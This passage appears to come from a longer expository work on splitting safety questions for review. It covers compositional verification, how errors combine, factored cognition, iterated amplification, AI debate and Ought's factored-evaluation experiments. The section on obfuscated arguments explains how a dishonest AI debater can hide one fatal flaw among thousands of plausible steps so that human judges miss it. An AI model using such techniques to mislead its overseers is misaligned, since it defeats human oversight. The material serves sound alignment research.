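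Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems?*, sets out what such an alternative would need. Unexpected interactions either use a pathway that nobody knew about or involve unexpected behaviour along a known pathway. Aircraft engineers block the unknown pathways by *partitioning*. An autopilot and a flight management system once had separate computers, but in modern aircraft they may share one. Special software and network hardware then stop a fault in either system from overwriting the other's memory or using up its processing time. Engineers can then check the known pathways by assume-guarantee reasoning.

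He demonstrates part of this on a *self-checking pair*, two identical processors that do the same calculation while a checker compares their results and raises an alarm if they differ. Rushby used an automated search to find ways the pair could still deliver a wrong result. Each one revealed a missing assumption, which he added before searching again, ending up with four assumptions. The pair can fail if both processors are faulty and make the same mistake. Less obviously, it can fail when neither processor is faulty, if the part that distributes the input sends each of them a different wrong value and both values happen to produce the same output. Testing either processor alone could never reveal this problem, but comparing the inputs as well as the outputs fixes it.

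In 2011, Rushby thought it generally infeasible to guarantee by such methods that a critical property always holds. Later work has extended them. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that program modules verified separately, even with different techniques, stay safe in combination if they respect formal conditions at their boundaries.

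*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) applies the idea to physical systems under the control of a neural network. Engineers start from the safety property of the whole system and work out a condition ψ for the network to meet. They then need two proofs:

- The actual network meets ψ.
- For every possible controller f, if f meets ψ, then the whole system with f in control is safe.

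If a network chose the agent's moves in the grid game, ψ might be that it never picks a square within one space of a guard. Specialised software can try to prove the first statement without knowing anything else about the game. The second still concerns the whole system, but one condition replaces the millions of numbers inside the network. The split therefore moves Leveson's system-level question into the proof that the parts suffice, where someone still has to describe the sensors, the motors and the surroundings correctly.

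Leveson herself says that systems theory should add to the study of components, not replace it, so the remaining disagreement is whether people can know the interactions well enough. Interactions are easier to know between program modules with exact interfaces than in a car, and easier in a car than in a hospital where staff improvise. *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems* (2009) identifies special cases in which engineers can partly divide an emergent safety goal. The study derived goals for the main subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle, then monitored both these and the vehicle's own goals while it ran. Monitoring both levels is a practical test of the split, because if the vehicle breaks its goal while every subsystem meets its own, the subsystem goals don't fully cover the vehicle's.

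### How leaf errors combine

An exact split gives the right result when every leaf answer is correct, but people make mistakes. Suppose a split has 20 leaf questions, each answer is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each answer to be right about 99.7% of the time.

A wrong leaf answer doesn't always make the final answer wrong, and its effect depends on whether it is a mistaken "yes" or a mistaken "no". Under a rule that accepts a system only if all 20 answers are "yes", one mistaken "no" is enough to reject a safe system. But an unsafe system with a single flaw, covered by only one question, is accepted only if the judge misses that flaw and nobody mistakenly answers "no" to any of the other 19 questions. The table compares judges who are equally accurate whether the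 correct answer is "yes" or "no" with judges who have a strong affirmation bias.

| Accuracy on each leaf question | Safe system rejected | Unsafe system accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 95% whether the true answer is "yes" or "no" | 64% | 2% |
| 99% when it is "yes", 50% when it is "no" | 18% | 41% |

With unbiased judges, splitting the question reduces false passes but increases false alarms. With biased judges, it does little to reduce false passes, because catching the flaw depends on the one judge who sees it. Both rows assume that some question covers the flaw. If none does, better judges are more likely to accept the unsafe system, because they are more likely to answer "yes" correctly to all 20 questions.

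The same calculation applies to an argument whose steps go to different judges. Suppose an argument has five steps, all sound, and each judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound steps. If the judges' errors are independent, all five steps pass with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. For 90% of such arguments to pass, each judge could wrongly reject only about 2% of sound steps.

Asking several people the same question can reduce these errors. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

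0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Having three independent judges answer each of the 20 leaf questions, and taking the majority answer, would raise the chance of getting all 20 right from 36% to 86% if each judge is right 95% of the time. This would take 60 judgements instead of 20.

The gain disappears if all three judges get the same 20% of questions wrong, because the majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. The self-checking pair has this weakness when both processors make the same mistake, and evidence about an AI system has it when several tests rest on the same false assumption. A majority of seven independent judges, each right 80% of the time, is right about 97% of the time. But if every judge gets the same 10% of questions wrong, adding more judges can't raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

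### A limit on doubt that does not need independence

People seldom know whether errors are independent, but there is a bound on the total doubt that holds either way. Suppose a claim C, such as "the robot is safe", rests on ten subclaims, each with a 1% chance of being false. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that the subclaims don't suffice, meaning that a system could satisfy all ten and still be unsafe.

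Call the subclaims S₁ to S₁₀, and write T for the statement that they suffice. If all eleven statements are true, C must be true. So if C is false, at least one of the eleven is false, and the probability that C is false can't be higher than the probability that at least one of them is. That probability in turn can't be higher than the sum of the eleven separate doubts, because adding them counts any case in which several statements fail together more than once. Therefore:

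P(C is false) ≤ 10 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.12

The remaining doubt is at most 12%, however the statements depend on one another. If all eleven statements were independent, the chance that at least one was false would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.98, or about 11.4%, so assuming independence would barely improve the bound here.

Rushby takes the basic result from Ernest Adams's work on probability logic. His own example contains only the ten subclaims and gives at most 10% doubt, because he wants every reasoning step to be a strict deduction. Any doubt about whether the subclaims suffice has to be added as another premise, as T is here. He considers such estimates too crude and pessimistic to measure confidence in a real system, and they become useless for long lists. With 100 subclaims at 1% doubt each, the upper bound on doubt is 100%, but if the subclaims are independent, there is a 37% chance that all are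 true. Engineers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in assurance cases.

The bound on total doubt shows how much one weak subclaim matters. If the doubt about one of Rushby's ten subclaims rises from 1% to 50% while the others stay at 1%, the bound rises from 10% to 59%. Raising the doubt about all ten to 5% would raise the bound only to 50%.

The figures in the sum must be the doubts that remain after someone has weighed the evidence. Evidence that merely favours a subclaim is not enough, as Rushby illustrates with a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace leaves the chance that it is red at 1 in 2.

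The doubt about whether the subclaims suffice is the hardest figure to justify. For the seven questions about the grid game, it is close to zero, because anyone can count the guards and the steps. For a hospital robot, 2% would be little more than a guess about hazards that nobody has thought of. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* describes a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini that requires less precision. Engineers would rate their ignorance about each part of a system as low, medium or high, then combine the ratings using set rules for "and" and "or". If the result were too high, they would consider replacing a poorly understood component with a simpler one.

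## The argument that any hard question can be split, and its critics

An exact split is useful only if somebody can find it. According to the *factored cognition hypothesis*, people can keep dividing any question until every remaining sub-question is as small as the fifteen-minute tasks in Ought's project. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought presented the idea as an open question in talks in 2018.

Stuhlmüller argued that the method has no built-in limit. People who pass each other short messages can carry out any algorithm, because each of them can do one small step of it. If they fail to solve a problem, it must be because they couldn't work out the right algorithm in short tasks. The problems that looked particularly challenging to him were those people normally solve by learning new concepts over a long time, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. He wasn't sure how to divide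 them, but suggested starting by spelling out what the relevant parts of the textbook mean.

The method can also need an absurd number of people. If each person asks two sub-questions, a tree with 100 levels needs about 10³⁰ people.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to get the answers of such a tree without staffing it. In *iterated amplification*, a person works with several copies of an AI model, and the model learns to imitate the whole group:

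1. At first the model answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions, without help. The model learns to copy those answers.
2. The person takes a slightly harder question, divides it into easy ones, passes these to copies of the model and combines what comes back. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
3. The person repeats the second step with the improved model and harder questions.

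As the researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), a model that has learned to imitate a person with such helpers is imitating a tree two levels deep, and each further round deepens the tree. A hundred rounds could in theory approximate the tree of 10³⁰ people.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the splitting with a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. The person in charge asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. One helper splits the question about usefulness into how many people would use each design, which groups each would serve badly and how often services would be late. Another helper estimates future use from current passenger numbers, after correcting for errors in the counts. The helper working on usefulness might then report that one design would carry more people but serve the outer suburbs badly,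 and the person in charge would weigh that against the cost. The answers are combined using a person's judgement about what matters, which the model is supposed to learn too.

This kind of split doesn't have to be complete. If ten copies of the model do even 10% better together than one copy does alone, the model can learn from their combined answers. A safety committee needs more than this improvement, because a split can improve the average answer and still have a coverage gap.

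Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the procedure that did the splitting, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. But that procedure was a program written by hand for each task, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split real questions.

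Training also discards the tree of sub-questions. The finished model answers in a single step and may reason quite differently from the people and copies it imitated. A safety reviewer who asked it whether a robot was safe would get an answer but no leaf questions to check.

### Debate and the single path

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed showing a judge one path through the tree. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate doesn't cover beaches or the weather, but if both debaters are skilled,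 this one exchange is evidence about all the others they could have had, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

Counting prime numbers shows how much work splitting a question can save. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and because those two counts must add up to her total, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half again, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the additions and whether that number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers.

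Irving and colleagues turned this into a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For any problem in this class, there is a fast judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer after a manageable number of statements. A judge who checks only one side's answer and evidence can handle only NP, the class of problems where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any question debate can settle, the number of items of the debate the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly fixed number.

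The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. The theorem also assumes the judge is an algorithm that handles the last small step correctly every time. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people. They worry about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. If judges also tend to answer "valid", as the capture-the-flag players did, a debater defending an unsafe system starts with an advantage.

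### Obfuscated arguments

The weak assumption turned out to be that debaters play perfectly. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

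Suppose an argument has 1,000 plausible steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 different steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 950 for a 95% chance. The honest debater can't point the judge to the flaw and can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being false. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. In either case, a judge who checks 20 steps will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

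Such arguments are easy to construct. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false.

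Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A fast test can show, without finding any factors, that a huge number isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to find a factor to say which.

A debater with unlimited computing power would find the factor, so the theorem about PSPACE still holds, but real debaters have limited computing power. They could write out their arguments in full for checking, but only if the arguments are short enough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short in its own terms and still take far too many steps to write in a form that people can judge. Iterated amplification has a similar problem, because a split may contain sub-questions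 that the model can't answer, and a wrong answer built on them can look just like a right one.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to Bob's error. In most rounds, that error is the difference between his estimate for a claim and what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it is the difference between his estimate and a person's judgement.

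In the argument with 1,024 steps and one unknown flaw, Bob says the conclusion is false and each step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one. Alice can bet that the step they end up with is more likely to be true than he says. She wins about a thousandth of a point 1,023 times out of 1,024 and loses almost a whole point the other time, so on average she gains nothing. If Alice's argument is sound and Bob keeps lying about it, his estimates must eventually contradict either each other or the person's judgement, and Alice can win points from the contradiction.

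Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob can find estimates that she can't beat by much on average, with computing effort comparable to hers. This works only if each claim has few parts. Their upper bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 64 when a claim has two parts and more than a billion when it has ten.

An honest Alice needs to know the answers to her own sub-questions, and she needs a *stable* argument. Suppose each sub-question's answer has at most a probability ε of changing. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, however the changes are correlated. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies show this is stable with ρ = 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 20, which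 is another form of the earlier rule for adding up doubts. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in how an early version of the proof defined stability.

Without stability, Bob can defeat a true argument by casting a little doubt on each of many steps. An honest Bob can still defeat false arguments on average. An unstable argument therefore leads to false alarms rather than false passes, so the method gives up some usefulness to protect safety.

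### How fragile a safety argument is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives simpler rules with a stronger guarantee. Alice divides her claim into sub-questions and answers each one. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual answers, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one answer at random for further debate, with odds that depend on how much each answer matters, so he doesn't need any idea where the flaw is.

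Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a false answer, and ten independent picks would find one about 95% of the time. If she says that 50 papers support it, one error would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance may be only 2%. The rules can forbid such fragile arguments.

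The saving grows with depth. Splitting each question into 99 sub-questions, three levels deep, produces 970,299 leaf questions. If every level is as robust as in the first example, a single run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 runs are enough to catch it 95% of the time. These probabilities hold for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions.

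Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that it can ask people questions but can't use any knowledge of how they reach their answers. This is a problem for safety arguments that accept a claim only if every answer is "yes", because that rule is the most fragile of all. The hospital committee and the exact split of the grid game both used it. By the theorem, if a claim depends on 1,000 separate "yes" answers, a judge who wants to be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not there is a flaw, needs to check at least 900 of them, so debate barely reduces the judge's work.

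Someone may find a sturdier argument for the same claim, such as one with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the parts that depend on strict logic, as it does with mathematical proofs, and debate could be used for the parts that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They see debate as one component of a wider safety case.

Neither method deals with coverage gaps. Both sets of proofs assume that correct answers to the sub-questions settle the original question, and Li and colleagues add that people must be able to verify this easily. People can do so for papers and a majority vote, but nobody on the hospital committee noticed that the list of questions had left out fire alarms.

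### The objection that finding the split is the hard part

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that people are bad at dividing problems and anyone who has worked in a company should know it. He called his argument a rant and warned that his considered view was milder. Suppose a business owner who knows what the business needs draws up a contract with a lawyer who knows contract law. Wentworth expects the result to be worse than what an owner who was also a contract expert would write alone, and he has seen the same thing happen with product designers and programmers. People have long had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they still have no general solution.

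Some work divides very well, as on an assembly line, but somebody had to find those divisions first. A method meant for every hard question also has to work for questions that nobody knows how to divide, and one such question anywhere in the tree of sub-questions can make the answer at the top unreliable.

A related objection is that some understanding doesn't fit into short messages. An engineer in the discussion of Wentworth's argument described teams of ten who constantly explained things to each other, and thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, which a specialist given only the laser question would never have suggested. Barnes and Christiano make a similar point about experts, whose long experience often justifies 90% confidence in something even though they couldn't write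 out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

Wentworth also thinks a large tree would favour persuasive answers over true ones, even if everyone in it meant well. People pass on whatever convinces them, so a convincing mistake can travel from the bottom of the tree to the top. A tree with more people produces more mistakes, and the most convincing ones travel furthest.

### Replies, and what small experiments can refute

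Wei Dai, another participant, replied that economists usually blame the failings of organisations on their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one model would have no such conflicts. Wentworth answered that people with the same goals still struggle to find out how much of a burden their requests place on each other. Someone else supported Wentworth with the example of a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules, until they agreed that each would pay a set price for any infection risk they brought home.

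The alignment researcher Rohin Shah also replied that a company has to teach its way of working to every new employee, but copies of one model need to learn it only once, so they can use a much more elaborate system. Wentworth accepted this point and said that researchers should prioritize testing such systems on people.

Shah also replied that a tree of 10³⁰ helpers could use methods that would be hopeless for a small team, such as trying an enormous number of possible splits. He therefore doesn't expect a few people working in short shifts to solve hard textbook exercises, and he wouldn't give up the hypothesis if they failed. He had predicted that Ought's experiment, in which programmers passed a problem along in short shifts, would go badly. In his view, Ought chose tasks where success would have helped to show that the approach was safe but failure would not have refuted it.

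Wentworth objected that organisations usually get worse as they grow, so anyone who expects the opposite at an untried size needs a reason. Shah may be right that small experiments can't refute the hypothesis in its most ambitious form, but that also leaves little evidence for it, because the successful tests of iterated amplification used splits that programmers had written in advance.

Engineers and safety committees only need to split questions about one particular system, and they can usually spend more than fifteen minutes on each part. They also work in small groups, so experiments with small groups can show whether splitting helps them, regardless of what a tree of 10³⁰ helpers might achieve.

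## Experiments in which each judge sees one step

In 2018 and 2019, Ought tested factored cognition on groups of people. It first asked them to solve problems in small pieces, and later to judge arguments in small pieces, which is closer to what a safety reviewer does.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

In the autumn of 2018, volunteers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each volunteer had ten minutes with a code editor and a shared document for notes, then left both to the next volunteer, who had not seen the earlier work. The relay ended when somebody found the right answer.

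Ought (2018) reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work. They solved four problems, but this 10% success rate is hard to interpret. Each problem received only 70 minutes of work on average, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some relays may have failed only because nobody picked them up again. Some volunteers couldn't have solved such puzzles alone either, and Ought had no comparison group of people who worked alone.

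The handovers are more informative than the success rate. Some players opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and one recalled spending all ten minutes reading. The longest relay had 41 players and probably failed because of a mistake in a single line of code, which was still there at the end. Nobody could both understand the program and check it for errors in ten minutes, so later players built on the mistake without having found it.

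Players got further when someone had left them a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer can do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Ought also found that it helped when players spent part of their turn simplifying the notes, wrote checks for parts of the solution, and kept a list of next steps.

In a second series of experiments, seven to ten people at a time met online for an hour to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They divided each question into sub-questions and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many more questions with more time. It described both series as exploratory and said factored cognition seemed "neither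 surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### From doing the work to judging it

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them judge answers in pieces, which it called *factored evaluation*. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the example of a question about the nouns in a sentence. Instead of listing the nouns, as the old method required, a group only had to decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

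Ought gave four reasons:

- If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from small tasks.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku.
- Producing answers to interesting questions in pieces took enormous trees of sub-questions. Ought could shrink them by having well-informed people answer the easier branches, and by having opponents choose which branches to explore, but that was already close to factored evaluation.
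- A worked example shows an AI system what to do but not how bad a different attempt is. Judgements of better and worse can provide that signal in training.

The change also made the work more like safety assessment, where reviewers usually judge an argument that someone else has written. It made the experiments less informative about whether people can find a good split, since the experts now did more of the splitting.

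The first version was a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. Neither expert could lie about quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which a different judge chose between two answers to it.

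These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months and still had no verdict after 22 people had worked on 195 assignments covering 42 sub-questions. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their tricks suited only this game. Careless mistakes let the deceptive expert win, so Ought began giving the same sub-question to several people. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably, and it decided to test its own strategies on much smaller trees.

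### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought published the results of a simpler experiment in January 2020. An expert who worked for Ought read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which it was. The expert then used subclaims and quotations to make the most convincing case for the claim, true or false. A second expert tried to undermine each step, using only other quotations from the review.

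One tree claimed that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. In simplified form, it had four subclaims:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese communism.
3. The reviewer describes the politically charged reception of the film.
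4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This makes five steps to judge. For each subclaim, judges saw the quotations for it and the rebuttal quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. For the fifth step, judges saw the main claim, the four subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming the subclaims were. No judge saw the review or the other steps.

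Under the recombination rule, a tree passed only if every step passed. At least four people judged each step, and Ought compared the estimate at a chosen percentile with a chosen threshold. Suppose five judges give a step 30%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, the step fails, because the median is 70%. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, it passes, because that percentile is 60%.

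Ought built 51 trees and collected enough judgements on 49 of them, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. To find out whether the extra layer helped, it tested three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. Depth 2 was the full tree with subclaims. Ought collected 2,722 judgements in total, 1,552 of them at depth 2.

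### How well the judges did

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Success at the other depths therefore had to come from the evidence, not from hunches about films.

Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that worked best at each depth. It cared most about avoiding false passes, so it required *precision* above 80%, meaning that more than 80% of the accepted claims were true. Within that limit, it maximised *recall*, the share of true claims that the method accepted. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right.

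| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49 trees, but only the figures for depth 2 do so. The figures for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51. The difference is too small to change the overall result.

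At depth 2 the method made one false pass but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The best setting at this depth used the 1st percentile, which is practically the lowest estimate, with a threshold of 23%. One judge who gave a step 15% could therefore cause a whole tree to be rejected, and the average tree had about 32 judgements. Giving every judge near-veto power helps avoid false passes, but it also makes the method more likely to reject sound arguments.

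These results look better than they should, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the same data it scored them on. In the row for the bare claim, for example, judges who knew nothing about the films achieved perfect precision, because Ought found a setting at which only two claims passed and both happened to be true.

Other settings did much worse at depth 2. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60, recall was 0.50 and accuracy was 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, but recall fell to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55. Since 49% of all the claims were true, passing the test at either setting raised a claim's chance of being true only from 49% to 60%. Ought found few settings that gave both high precision and high accuracy.

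The sample was also small. Even if Ought had fixed the best setting in advance, getting 10 of 11 accepted claims right would be compatible with a true precision from about 59% to nearly 100%.

Judges who saw a single step could still detect some bad arguments. Ought looked for trees with at least one very weak step, where the 25th percentile of the estimates was below 25%. It found nine among the 25 trees for false claims and one among the 24 for true claims. About two thirds of the false claims therefore had no step that looked this bad.

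Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even when the claim was false. This resembles the affirmation bias in the capture-the-flag experiment, although the judges here were answering much smaller questions. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) reports that the team itself considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

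To justify splitting a question, depth 2 needs to beat depth 1, because beating depth 0 shows only that people judge better with evidence than without it. The verdicts were right for 34 of 49 trees at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two differ. The extra layer brought no clear gain even though depth 2 had more than four times as many judgements and the judges of its top steps could see up to 400 characters of subclaims besides the rebuttals, compared with 200 characters of supporting quotations at depth 1.

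### Evidence that nobody missed

To study individual errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. It counted nine false passes and 12 false alarms, although the precision and accuracy it reports for this setting fit eight false passes. In eight of the nine, judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also contained steps that Ought thought were too complicated.

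Judges overlooked a gap in the tree about the banned film. The reviewer admired the film and was excited that it was spreading, but wanted people to see its artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The four subclaims establish that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad *because* it would spread the politics, or even that the reviewer cared about spreading them.

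More careful work on the four subclaims would not have helped. The people judging whether the reviewer was excited did not see the claim about politics, so they had no reason to ask what the excitement was about. Only the judges of the top step could notice the missing link, and because they had not read the review, they had to imagine a different reason for the excitement and realise that no subclaim ruled it out. Psychologists have tested this kind of oversight more directly by leaving branches out of lists of possible causes.

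A safety argument can have the same gap. Suppose one test shows that a hospital robot stops for people, and another shows that it can travel through the wards with a full load. Both results may be correct, but neither shows that the robot stops for people when fully loaded. Reviewers who each see one result won't find this gap, and the reviewer who sees both may assume somebody tested the combination.

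The experiment's rules made such gaps harder to expose. The second expert knew what was wrong with the argument about the film but could answer only by quoting the review, and so had no way to state what the argument had left out. Ought proposed letting this expert write claims as well. It might have been enough for the expert to write that no subclaim identified what the reviewer was excited about, but Ought had not tried this when it published the results.

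Quotations could also mislead when read without the rest of the text. One false claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the film's characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Anyone who read the whole review would learn that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through a review perhaps 5,000 characters long, and the second expert had only 200 characters to correct the impression.

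Scattered evidence caused false alarms too. In one review, a paragraph described a decent woman who suffers small humiliations, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the book she is reading. The whole paragraph made the film sound good, but no single sentence did, so a short quotation could not show this. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the 12 false alarms. The expert who built the tree had made mistakes in eight of the 12, such as writing subclaims that were too specific.

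Some of these errors may not have been the judges' fault. Ought decided that three of the nine false passes involved claims that weren't necessarily false, and that the truth was unclear in five of the 12 false alarms. The answer key was doubtful for eight of the 21 errors, even though Ought had asked its experts for claims they were at least 90% sure about.

### Comparisons the experiment lacked

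Ought did not compare the judges who saw single steps with a group of ordinary readers who had the same total time to judge the same claims from the whole review. A review of 5,000 characters takes about four minutes to read, while the average full tree needed 32 separate judgements, each with a written explanation. One person who read the whole review might well have done better in less time. Ought used short texts to imitate problems that are too big for one person. This is a reasonable way to start, but it means the experiment can't show that splitting works better than looking at the whole.

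It would also have been useful to have a group of judges who saw the complete tree. Comparing their answers would have shown whether separating the steps kept judges from noticing that the argument about the banned film was incomplete, or whether the cause was the argument itself or how people read arguments. In most versions of debate, the judge sees the whole exchange.

The choice of claims limits the results further. Ought told its experts, who knew the purpose of the experiment, to pick claims that suited a two-level tree, and the same person wrote both the claim and the case for it. Ought also changed the instructions slightly during data collection. Many judges worked on several steps of the same tree, though Ought excluded judgements from people who said this had influenced them. Ought listed most of these problems itself and recommended choosing the settings in advance next time.

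Claims about film reviews are also very different from claims about safety. A person can check a claim about what a reviewer thinks by reading one page, and nobody in the experiment could forge a quotation. A claim that a robot never harms anyone covers behaviour that nobody has seen, and the test reports behind it may be wrong. Judges of a real system would have more at stake, which might make them more careful, but they would have no expert who had already read the whole answer.

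The reliability of accepted claims also depends on what proportion of all the claims are true. Half of Ought's claims were true. If only one in ten had been, and the best setting had still accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones, only about 54% of the accepted claims would have been true, instead of 91%. A committee using such a method would need to know how often the arguments it receives are sound.

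### What Ought did next

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments in late 2019 without testing the five-level trees and whole collections of books it had hoped to try. It turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still called factored cognition and factored evaluation "unproven". Wei Dai later commented under Evans's post that the film experiment did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had become of the research.

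In August 2022, staff at Ought described some of the difficulties with their experiments. Choosing a task had been about as hard as designing the method, and when an experiment failed, they couldn't tell whether the method or the task was at fault. Their findings "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task. They preferred to build a product because users gave them real tasks.

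By then researchers were using Elicit to help them read scientific papers, and language models were answering the sub-questions. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, a program could ask whether the participants knew who received which treatment, and whether the researchers knew. It could then split the question about participants until a model only had to say whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. This leaf question is much better than most of those in the film experiment, because the paragraph contains everything needed to answer it.

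*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved such programs. A developer who knew the right answers used the record of a failed run to find the step that had gone wrong, then divided that step further or rewrote it. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at assessing whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% at answering questions about papers on language processing.

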